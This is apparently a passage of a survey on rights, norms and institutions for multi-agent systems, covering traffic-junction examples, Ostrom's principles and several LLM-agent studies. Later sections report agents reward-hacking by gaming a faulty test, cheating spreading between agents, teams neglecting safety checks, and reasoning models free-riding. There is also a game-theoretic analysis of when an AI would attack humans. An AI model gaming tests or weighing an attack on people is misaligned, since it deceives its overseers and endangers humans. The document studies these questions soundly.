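| Position | What the holder has | The other party has | At the junction |
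|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | can demand something of another agent | a duty | a car with a reservation can demand that other cars keep off its tiles |
| Liberty, or privilege | no duty to refrain from an act | no claim against the act | a car may choose any exit |
| Power | can change a legal relation | a liability | the manager can grant a reservation, which creates duties for other cars |
| Immunity | another agent cannot change its position | a disability | no other car can cancel the reservation |

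A liberty gives its holder much less than a claim does. If two cars are at liberty to take the last parking space, the one that arrives second has no grounds for complaint. If that car had booked the space, it would have a claim to it, and the other car would have a duty to leave it free. Designers of multi-agent systems usually want to combine the two, so that an agent may act and others must not obstruct it.

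Immunities determine how secure a right is. Huhns and Singh point out that someone may have the power to let another agent read their files but not the power to withdraw that permission later. The junction's designer must similarly decide whether the manager can cancel reservations. A manager with that power can stop the traffic when a pedestrian steps out, but no car can then fully rely on its reservation. The designer could reasonably make reservations immune to cancellation by other cars but not by the manager.

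*The Rights of Agents* (Krogh, 1995) was an early attempt to bring concepts of rights into multi-agent systems. *Hohfeld in cyberspace and other applications of normative reasoning in agent technology* (Krogh, 1999) then applied normative reasoning to the languages used to program agents and to send messages between them. Programmers may not need new logical operators to represent rights. Pace and Schapachnik, in *Types of Rights in Interacting Two Party Systems*, show that for two parties to a contract, claims, freedoms, powers and immunities all reduce to the presence or absence of permissions and obligations to do or not do something.

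### Rights in an agreement

*Rights and commitment in multi-agent agreements* (Norman, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) uses rights to make agreements between agents more flexible. In its example, an agent wants to put a question to the members of a special interest group. It can send the question without permission, but the group may then block its messages. The group's representative therefore grants it the right to ask, on condition that it sends the group a summary of the answers.

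The agreement doesn't commit the agent to asking. It commits the agent only to sending a summary if it does ask. If the parties had instead agreed on a joint plan, they would have had to decide in advance which members would answer and when, and plan again if one of them became unavailable. Simplified, the agreement has two parts:

Agree(true, Right(agent, representative, ask))

Agree(agent has asked, agent sends summary)

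The first item in each pair of brackets is a condition, and the second is the right or action that takes effect once the condition holds. Right(x, y, a) means that y has granted x the right to do a. Everyone bound by the agreement must not do anything that would remove a precondition of a. If the junction's reservations worked this way, a car bound by the agreement could not park across another car's entry lane.

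An agent has a right in this system only if its role carries the right or another agent grants it. The lack of a prohibition isn't enough. The designer chooses whether an agent can use a right once, like an option to buy goods, or repeatedly, like a vote, and whether the agent can pass the right on. For example, a trader can sell an option, but a member of parliament can't let someone else ask questions of ministers. A car's reservation should clearly work only once, but letting cars trade reservations might be useful.

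These rights bind only the agents that are party to the agreement, so an agreement between one car and the manager would put no duty on a third car. The duty not to obstruct can also be too strong. If two cars are party to an agreement that gives each the right to take the last parking space, the definition read literally forbids either from taking it, because that would stop the other. Norman and colleagues note that they do not fully cover how commitments end, and give the example that nobody should expect to cash a cheque indefinitely.

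### Alonso's proposal

Alonso's rights bind the whole group and require it to protect the holder. Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow, in *Right-based Coordination for Environments with Changing Complexity* (2013), state the definition in three parts. If an agent has the right to a set of actions, then:

1. The agent may perform any action in the set, subject to certain constraints.
2. No other agent may do anything that stops it from exercising the right.
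3. The group must prevent such obstruction and, if necessary, punish the offender.

In Hohfeld's terms, the holder of a right has a liberty to act, a claim against every other agent, and a claim to the group's protection. This last claim entitles the holder to ask for help when another agent breaks the terms of their interaction, much as farmer C could file a grievance over the missing water.

Rights are attractive because their holders can decide not to use them. A car with the right to go first can let through a car carrying an injured passenger. The earlier progress rule does not allow this, because it makes a waiting car enter as soon as the safety rules permit.

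A right that gives one agent more freedom restricts the others. If every car had the right to enter an empty junction, two cars arriving together would each have a duty not to obstruct the other, and neither could use its right without breaking that duty. The designer would have to specify which right takes priority, which is much the same work as designing a social law. The group's duty to prevent obstruction also adds work, because someone has to watch for it. On a road, physically stopping an obstructive car could be more dangerous than the obstruction.

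### A test in simulated traffic

Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow compared three kinds of driver at a simulated junction with traffic lights, where cars approached from four directions:

- **Free agents** tried to reach their exits in the best way they could, using a utility function that rewarded speed and penalised crashes.
- **Rule-bound agents** went on green and stopped on yellow and red. On two-lane roads, their lane also limited which way they could turn. They stopped if another car got in front of them inside the junction.
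- **Rights-based agents** had the right to enter on green, to enter whenever the junction was empty, to drive wherever they wanted, and not to be obstructed inside the junction. They used the same utility function as the free agents where their rights allowed it.

The experiment covered single-lane and two-lane roads, each with four levels of traffic. These are the results for the busiest two-lane case:

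| | Free | Rights-based | Rule-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that entered | 12,408 | 6,557 | 6,045 |
| Cars that got through | 4,064 | 6,508 | 6,371 |
| Cars that crashed | 8,336 | 45 | 32 |
| Average speed | 3 | 22 | 23 |
| Average time in the junction | 34 | 23 | 23 |

About two thirds of the free agents crashed, compared with fewer than 1% of either the rights-based or the rule-bound agents. The rights-based agents got 137 more cars through than the rule-bound agents, about 2% more, but had 13 more crashes. Neither kind crashed on single-lane roads.

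Alonso and Kristofersson-Izmajlow conclude that in complex situations, agents with rights behave like agents bound by rules but keep their autonomy. They call the results "very preliminary" and report no measure of variation, so a difference of 13 crashes could be due to chance. They hypothesized that rights would prove efficient as traffic became more difficult, but the comparison of crashes on two-lane roads weakly suggests the opposite.

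| Crashes on two-lane roads | Lightest traffic | Second level | Third level | Heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 217 | 429 | 2,495 | 8,336 |
| Rights-based | 4 | 25 | 37 | 45 |
| Rule-bound | 12 | 40 | 32 | 32 |

The rights-based agents crashed less often than the rule-bound agents in the two lighter conditions and more often in the two heavier ones. Across all four conditions, the total numbers of crashes were almost equal, at 111 and 116.

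The data also contain errors. In the busiest case, more rule-bound cars left the junction than entered it. The figure of 6,045 entries is probably a misprint for 6,405, which would match the exits and crashes almost exactly. The labels for the traffic levels can't be right either. If a new car arrived every 50, 100, 300 or 500 time steps, as labelled, the first condition should be the busiest, but the number of cars rises from the first to the fourth. A run also lasted only 100 steps, so a car that arrived every 500 steps would never have appeared.

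Even with clean data, the experiment would be a poor test of rights as Alonso defines them. The rights mostly repeat the traffic rules, with added permissions to enter an empty junction on red and to choose any direction from any lane. Giving the rule-bound agents the same two permissions might have produced the same gain. The most distinctive part of the proposal is that the group must prevent or punish obstruction, but none of the listed rights required this. The free agents were also a weak comparison because they reacted only to what they could see in front of them.

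### Agents that decide whether to accept a rule

A right gives an agent choices under the rules, but an agent might also choose whether to accept the rules. Earlier work, including by Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, listed reasons to reject a norm. For example, the issuer may have no authority over the agent, may have exceeded its competence, or may be serving its own interests instead of the group's.

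López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, object that some of these reasons are too strict. An employer issues most of a company's rules to make a profit, and the staff accept them anyway because they want to keep their jobs. An agent's reason for accepting a rule can therefore differ from the issuer's reason for making it.

In their model, an agent joins a society if

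importance(goals the society helps) ≥ importance(goals its duties hinder).

Suppose a car gives an importance of 8 to reaching the station safely, which the reservation scheme helps with, and 3 to never having to stop, which the scheme hinders. The car joins because the first goal matters more to it. These values depend on the car's motivations, so it may want to leave if its motivations change. It may still stay because another member threatens it, or because it has a favour to return, a friend in the group who needs help or a duty to finish. A borrower, for instance, can't leave a credit bureau before repaying the loan.

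Once inside the institution, the agent adopts a new rule if a recognised authority issued it, the rule applies to the agent, and the agent hasn't already adopted it and has a reason to stay. The agent decides later whether to obey the rule, by weighing the goals that obedience would hinder against those that the punishment would hinder. If it disobeys, it accepts the punishment and drops any goals that the punishment makes impossible.

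Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, simulated agents that decided in different ways whether to comply with norms. Social agents always complied, rebellious agents never did, and selfish agents complied when rewards or punishments made it worthwhile. A fourth kind complied unless a norm conflicted with its goals, in which case it decided as a selfish agent would. Each test ran for 500 steps, and the share of norms that conflicted with the agents' goals varied from none to all.

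Agents in all-rebel societies satisfied the fewest of their goals, because nobody did anything for anyone else. But in mixed societies, rebels always satisfied more of their goals than the other members did. The simulation carried out every punishment, so the punishments must have hindered the rebels' goals less than obedience would have. Lopez y Lopez expects that compliant agents might eventually leave for other societies, which would hurt the rebels, but the agents in these experiments could not leave.

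Agents therefore benefited from their liberty to reject rules only while enough others obeyed. An institution that grants this liberty needs sanctions that meet the deterrence condition, or it will reward the agents that contribute least.

### Does joining count as consent?

Arguably, an agent that joins an institution voluntarily has consented to its rules and has no complaint about the choices it loses. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) treats every norm in an open system as voluntarily accepted, because agents can "vote with their feet" by staying out or leaving.

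Their institution assigns rights and responsibilities while the system runs, using rules triggered by events. An ambulance could gain priority when a call comes in and lose it when the call ends. They often pair one agent's responsibility with another's right. For example, if an official must decide a benefits claim by a deadline, the claimant has a right to a decision by then. An agent can then see what it gets in return for the duties it accepts.

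Joining an institution is weak evidence of consent if the agent has no real alternative. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, recalls a similar problem in political philosophy. John Locke held that a society's laws bind only people who consent to them, but also that merely living in a place counts as tacit consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent empty, because the government then treats people who never agreed the same as people who did. She thought it more important to ask whether the government is morally good.

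Singh lists conditions for valid consent. The person consenting must communicate their consent, act without coercion, have true and complete information, be mentally fit and pay attention. Whoever asks for consent must not mislead them or have power over them. If the only road to a hospital runs through the junction, a car's consent to the manager's terms is hardly free.

It is also unclear how a simple program could be mentally fit or pay attention. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues suggest that regulations apply instead to the people or organisations that most agents in commerce represent, just as a business owner remains responsible for tax forms that an accountant prepares. On this view, the car's owner has to consent. But Singh points out that people accept software licences because the terms are complex and non-negotiable, so a car owner's click may not be valid consent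 either.

Consent also can't justify rules to people who never joined the institution. A pedestrian has not agreed to let cars decide when to ignore a red light, but bears much of the risk.

### Regulating agents without controlling them

Noriega and colleagues favour designs that respect participants' autonomy by leaving them able to break the rules. Their example is ordinary trade, where nobody can force a seller to ship the goods or a buyer to pay, so the two make a contract or rely on the rules of the marketplace. If one cheats, the other looks to a public agency, an industry board or a third party chosen by both sides to enforce the contract or rules. The agents could also elect a governor to enforce rules they have written together. Such an institution still limits what agents may do, but gives them some control over who enforces the limits.

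Technology partly determines whether an institution blocks an action or regulates it. A bank's computer can prevent an account from being overdrawn, because the account exists inside the computer, but it can't prevent a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. An institution may therefore leave agents free to disobey either out of respect for their autonomy or because it can't stop them.

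### Rights for an agent's own sake

A reservation gives a car a claim against other cars because this gets passengers across safely, whether or not the car has interests of its own. A right owed to an agent for its own sake would depend on whether the agent has interests that others can harm, such as an interest in avoiding suffering. The arguments for rights as a design device do not settle whether agents have such interests.

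Some philosophers and lawyers defend rights for machines on grounds other than suffering. Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that people who work with a robot can owe it something as a partner, even if it has no feelings. For example, if a person and a robot are carrying a table together and the person lets go without warning, an onlooker might say that the person had no right to do that. The argument rests on intuitions about when such criticism is justified. Someone could reply that the person wronged the table's owner, not the robot.

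*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo) develops four possible routes to rights for AI agents. One tests whether the foundations of agency law, which governs how one party acts for another, extend to AI agents. Another starts from how deeply these agents are embedded in social life, which pressures people to make sense of what the agents do.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a different reason, which is human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that present law traps humans and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. These illustrative pay-offs have that structure:

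| Pay-offs (humans, AI) | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more, so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which the law already gives to corporations. These rights would allow many small trades that benefit both humans and AI systems, so either side would lose future gains by attacking the other. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety because it would not give either side anything to trade.

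A simple calculation shows how trade could change the decision. Suppose an AI system gains v from trade each year and values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now. An attack succeeds with probability p and is then worth G in total, while a failed attack leaves the system with nothing. The system does better by trading if

v / (1 − δ) > pG.

If each round of trade is worth v = 3 to the system and the discount factor δ is 0.9, trading indefinitely is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An attack that would gain G = 80 but has a 0.3 chance of success is worth 24, so the system trades. Without legal rights, the system can't keep what it earns, so v is close to zero and attacking is the better choice even when the chance of success is small.

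The main objection is that this balance may not last. If the system becomes powerful enough for an attack to succeed half the time, attacking is worth 40 and trade no longer protects anyone. The gains from trade may also shrink if AI systems learn to do everything humans could sell them. Property rights could speed up both changes, because a system that owns money can buy computing power and hire help. Keeping each trade small limits what either side can lose in one broken deal, but not how much power one side can accumulate over time.

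In Hohfeld's terms, if governments keep the power to cancel an AI system's property rights at will, the system has little reason to count on future trade. An immunity against cancellation would give it more reason to cooperate, but humans would lose a way to respond if it became dangerous. A designer could allow cancellation only after an independent court finds evidence of danger. This would protect humans only if the court could act, and enforce its ruling, before the system became too powerful to stop.

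### Safety rules and the liberty to disobey

Derakhshan and colleagues argue that a rational agent must be allowed to violate norms. For example, if a landslip blocks the left side of a British road, it would be absurd for a driver to crash into it or wait for someone to clear it instead of carefully passing on the right.

This example supports an exception to the rule, which is narrower than a liberty to disobey it. The designer can write that a car may cross the centre line if its own lane is blocked and the other lane is clear, and then test the new rule with a model checker. When Ethan's aircraft breaks the turn-right rule, it follows a ranking that people wrote beforehand. A liberty to break a safety rule whenever the agent thinks best would be much harder to test, because its effects would depend on every judgement the agent might make.

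Other agents also rely on safety rules. If the eastbound car were at liberty to disobey whenever it had a good enough reason, the westbound car could no longer treat the crossing as safe, even if the eastbound car rarely disobeyed.

The case for denying the liberty depends on whether the harm can be undone. Derakhshan and colleagues distinguish sanctions that deter violations from those that make up for them. A library fine makes up for the violation. If nobody else wants the book, the library may even prefer that the borrower keep it and pay. A library could therefore reasonably let borrowers choose. But a fine cannot make up for a pedestrian's death, and the pedestrian never agreed to the risk.

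An agent without this liberty can still have other rights. A car could have the liberty to decline to enter the crossing, a claim to a prompt answer from the manager, and the power to request an exception. It could also have a way to complain afterwards and perhaps a say in changing the rules. Declining to act is not always safe, as the aircraft without brakes shows, so the designer must write separate rules for emergencies in which every option is dangerous.

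Even with these rights, an ambulance whose request gets lost would have to ask again or wait for a human dispatcher to let it through, and a patient could die during the delay. A designer who accepts that risk is assuming that more people would die if every car could overrule the manager whenever it had high confidence in its reasons.

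## Rules that agents make, choose or learn

Agents subject to a bad rule may notice its faults before the designer does, so in some institutions the members vote on the rules or choose which set applies to them. Agents can also learn unwritten norms from how others behave and react.

### Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, which many people can use and which run out if overused. She found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that managed theirs under rules they had set themselves, although game theory predicted that self-interested users would ruin such resources. As she notes in *Beyond Markets and States*, studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

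Ostrom drew eight principles from the institutions that lasted. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), list them roughly as follows:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules for using and supplying the resource suit local conditions.
3. The people affected by the rules help to choose and change them.
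4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or accountable to them.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so they start small and grow with repeated violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' control of their institution.
8. Large systems consist of layers, with local institutions at the base.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, collective-choice rules govern how users change the operational rules, and constitutional rules govern how they change the collective-choice rules. Rules at the lower levels are easier to change.

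### One round of sharing a resource

Pitt and colleagues wrote the first six principles as axioms in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. Principle 7 held automatically because the model had no outside authority, and they left principle 8 for later work. One axiom, simplified, is

power to claim(a) ← member(a) ∧ no claim yet this round(a) ∧ sanction level(a) = 0

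The arrow means "if", and "power" means institutional power. A suspended agent can still send a claim, but the claim has no effect, just as a "granted" message from a passing lorry has no effect.

They then built a simulation that follows these axioms. A pool holds up to 10,000 units and serves 100 members, while 20 outsiders have no right to use it. Members serve as head, gatekeeper and monitor. Each member wants about 50 units in nine rounds out of ten, or about 4,500 units a round in total, but in lean periods the pool regains at most 3,500. Suppose it holds 3,600 units and 90 members want some:

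1. **Vote.** The head opens a ballot on how to share the pool. Members typically vote for a queue, which meets claims in full until the pool runs out, if the pool holds more than 7,500 units. Here they vote for rationing.
2. **Claim.** The 90 members claim 50 units each.
3. **Allocate.** The head divides 3,600 by 90 and allocates 40 units to each.
4. **Take.** Compliant members take 40 units. The others can take up to 20% more, which is 48, and some outsiders take units without any allocation.
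5. **Monitor.** The monitor checks a tenth of the members. Each check costs 50 units, so ten checks use as much as ten full claims.
6. **Sanction.** A first reported offence bars a member from claiming for five rounds, a second for ten and a third for fifteen. After another, the gatekeeper expels the member.
7. **Appeal.** A member can appeal, and the head cancels the sanction if the monitor had not reported that member in the previous 30 rounds.

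Pitt and colleagues ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 rounds. They compared the amount of the resource the agents obtained with a theoretical maximum of about 2.002 million units.

| Members' behaviour | Principles in use | Units obtained (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 1 and 2 | 780 |
| All comply | 1 to 3 | 1,993 |
| All comply | 1 to 4, frequent monitoring | 405 |
| All comply | 1 to 4, rare monitoring | 1,829 |
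| Half break rules, some by accident | 1 to 3 | 765 |
| Half break rules, some by accident | 1 to 4 | 1,000 |
| Half break rules, some by accident | 1 to 5 | 1,537 |
| Half break rules, some by accident | 1 to 6 | 1,581 |

When half the members broke the rules and nobody monitored them, the pool ran out before round 140 in four fifths of the institutions. Monitoring prevented most of these failures, but without graduated sanctions the institution expelled far more than half its members for a first offence, many of them for accidental violations. Graduated sanctions gave offenders a chance to reform. When every member complied, however, frequent monitoring used up the pool before round 150 in every run.

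Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Compliant members did best without principle 4. No institutions failed early without appeals, but adding appeals caused a few to do so because the head sometimes excused deliberate offences.

Voting produced a large gain because it let the members revise the sharing method promptly, in any round. Without principle 3, an outside body chose the method using the same test as the members, but only once every 50 rounds. A program that switched to rationing whenever the pool fell below 7,500 units would probably have done as well without a vote.

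### Choosing an institution with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language-model agents choose whether to live under sanctions at all. Seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent joins an institution with sanctions or one without, receives 20 tokens, and decides how many to contribute to its institution's shared project. Its pay-off from this stage is

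(20 − c) + 1.6C/N

where c is its own contribution, C is the total contributed in its institution, and N is the number of members. If all seven agents join the same institution, each token an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to it. A selfish agent therefore contributes nothing and keeps 20 tokens, although everyone would get 32 if all contributed fully.

In the sanctioning institution, agents then receive another 20 tokens. They can spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away from it. An agent that withholds its whole contribution gains about 15 tokens, so it loses overall if each of the other six spends one token to punish it. But each agent keeps more tokens if it leaves the punishing to the others.

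The table gives averages for each model. A free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
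| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The five lowest rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. In one round, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own pay-off.

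It isn't clear that reasoning itself caused this. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so they may share other features of their training. More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's average contribution, although it lowered its average pay-off. High-effort o3-mini and o1-preview had only one run each, compared with five for the others. The newest model was o3-mini, and the runs took place between January and March 2025, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026.

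The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the 2006 experiment on which the design is based, people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model preferred rewards. The most cooperative models never met a free rider in their own groups, so their results don't show how they would respond to one.

### Learning norms from others

Simulated agents can learn from punishment which norms to follow. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents forage for berries and learn by trial and error. One kind of berry is poisonous, but its effects are delayed, so an agent has trouble working out which berry harmed it. The agents benefit if eating this berry is taboo, because punishment from others helps them discover that it is harmful.

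Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned faster and more stably to punish violations and to comply, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The extra rule probably helped by giving them more practice at punishing and avoiding punishment. A designer might therefore use an arbitrary rule for training and drop it later, since it also deprives the agents of a safe source of food.

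*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) applies learning to cars at a simulated junction with no central manager. When a car foresees a conflict, it creates a neutral rule that it may go in that situation. With experience, the rule becomes an obligation or a prohibition, depending on which choice brings higher rewards. Cars pass what they have learned to newcomers with the same goals, so the newcomers don't have to guess hidden rules.

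The resulting norm may be unfair. If one road always has priority and its traffic is heavy, a car on the other road could wait indefinitely. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that they call guilt:

guilt = −β × max(other car's cost − own cost − c, 0)

Here β sets how strongly the car responds and c is the inequality it tolerates. Suppose β is 0.5, c is 5 seconds, and the other car has waited 25 seconds while this car has waited 10. The penalty is 5. If the car values going at 12 and yielding at 3, two such penalties reduce the value of going to 2, so it yields at the next encounter. In simulations, the method improved both fairness and total benefit. It assumes that cars report their waiting times and experience truthfully, but a manufacturer would have a reason to make its cars misreport them.

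Learned norms can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training a robot on children's stories, which may contain parenting norms that people have since abandoned.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can learn from each other to break rules as well as to keep them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

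Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which was marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the record included accepted code that cheated, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

A third of the agents had already cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Given that sentence, even agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The sentence was in effect a counts-as rule that rewarded the prohibited cheating.

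Agents still cheated after seeing that earlier cheats had been rejected. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. The record showed agents a working method as well as what the system tolerated, so the method remained useful even when it was marked as forbidden. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

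Warnings from honest teammates worked best early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat but had no tools to stop it from spreading. An institution should probably let such reports suspend an acceptance until someone has checked it.

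Cheating spread between agents on one problem but not on another. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Every task had the same kind of fault, so the rates may differ in other work.

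Something similar may have happened outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a shared message board. It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other, because those that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Making someone responsible for safety

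A team can also behave worse than its members would alone because nobody takes responsibility for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

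The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which made the lowest possible average cost per patient (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

Teams running Claude Mythos Preview caught a smaller share of the cases than the same model working alone, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how its teams will behave on another.

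Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed cases and try to fix them. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chat, mutual review and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help.

The researchers also tried naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. In the two software tasks, only the combination was reliable. Each measure alone gave uneven results, although the abstract presents both as effective. Even the combination left an 8-point gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. The lead made testing and repairs more likely, while the specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. The study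 covers only Claude models.

### Self-made and designed rules

The main arguments for letting agents set their own rules are that they know local conditions and may accept rules more readily if they helped to choose them. Ostrom's fieldwork supports the first argument where the agents are people. Whether the second applies to software agents depends on how they are programmed. An agent that only compares pay-offs is no more likely to obey a rule it helped to choose than an imposed one, so the institution still has to meet the deterrence condition.

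Members can also choose badly. Vaid's agents copied a forbidden practice that the system accepted, and teams in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues often failed to organise their own safety checks. A group may also favour itself and harm outsiders. For example, cars voting on the junction's rules could leave pedestrians too little time to cross.

Changing the rules also weakens any proof made beforehand, but how much depends on what the agents may change. In Pitt and colleagues' system, agents choose from a fixed list, with five ways to share a resource, two ways to admit members and two ways to expel them. A designer could check all 20 combinations in advance, along with the switches between them. If agents can write new rules, someone has to check each rule before it takes effect. Tools that synthesize rules automatically could help, but only with situations that their models include.

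*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) argues that people should design institutions for open societies of agents before the agents' habits become fixed. Ruan compared OpenClaw, a system whose users run independent agents that meet online, with a list of 64 functions derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Existing infrastructure covered at most 19% of them. Parsons was describing human societies, so agents may not need everything on the list. Vaid found that warnings work better before a cheat is accepted, which gives some support to Ruan's argument for designing institutions early.

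### A constitution for a building

Ghoroghi proposes combining the two approaches in buildings where agents represent tenants, operators and the electricity grid. The agents may change ordinary rules among themselves. Entrenched rules bind every agent and are harder to amend. A guard called the verifier checks each plan against both kinds of rule.

Ghoroghi decides which rules to entrench by comparing the worst harm that could follow if the parties present were free to change a rule with the worst harm that the delay and rigidity of entrenchment could cause. The first kind of harm often falls on people who are absent. If it is greater than the second, the rule belongs in the constitution.

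In Ghoroghi's worked example, the grid's agent asks an office building to cut its power use by 120 kilowatts on a summer afternoon. An ordinary rule requires rooms to stay between 21 and 26 °C, but the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment. An entrenched rule sets a ceiling of 28 °C, and changing it requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human's approval.

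The verifier's temperature forecasts have a margin of error of 1.2 degrees. The verifier checks ordinary rules against the central forecast, because the parties have agreed to share the risk that it is wrong, but checks entrenched rules against the worst case within the margin.

| Plan | Central forecast | Worst case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the water three degrees less | 27.5 °C | 28.7 °C | refused under both rules |
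| Cool the rooms beforehand, then cool the water two degrees less | 26.7 °C | 27.9 °C | accepted |

The operator's agent revises the plan after the refusal, and the verifier accepts the new version 47 seconds after the original request. The agents used local knowledge to reach a bargain, but they could not remove protections for people who weren't part of it. A designer could try to prove that the verifier never accepts a plan with a worst case above 28 °C, whatever ordinary rules the agents adopt, so that the proof would still hold if they changed the comfort range.

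This is a proposal with illustrative numbers rather than experimental results. Ghoroghi notes that real forecasts over several hours often have larger errors. With a margin of two degrees, the revised plan's worst case would also be 28.7 °C, and the verifier would refuse it. Wrong refusals are also hard to detect, because nobody can measure what a refused plan would have done. Ghoroghi suggests that human adjudicators hear appeals and rerun refused plans on a more detailed model, using the actual weather and occupancy.
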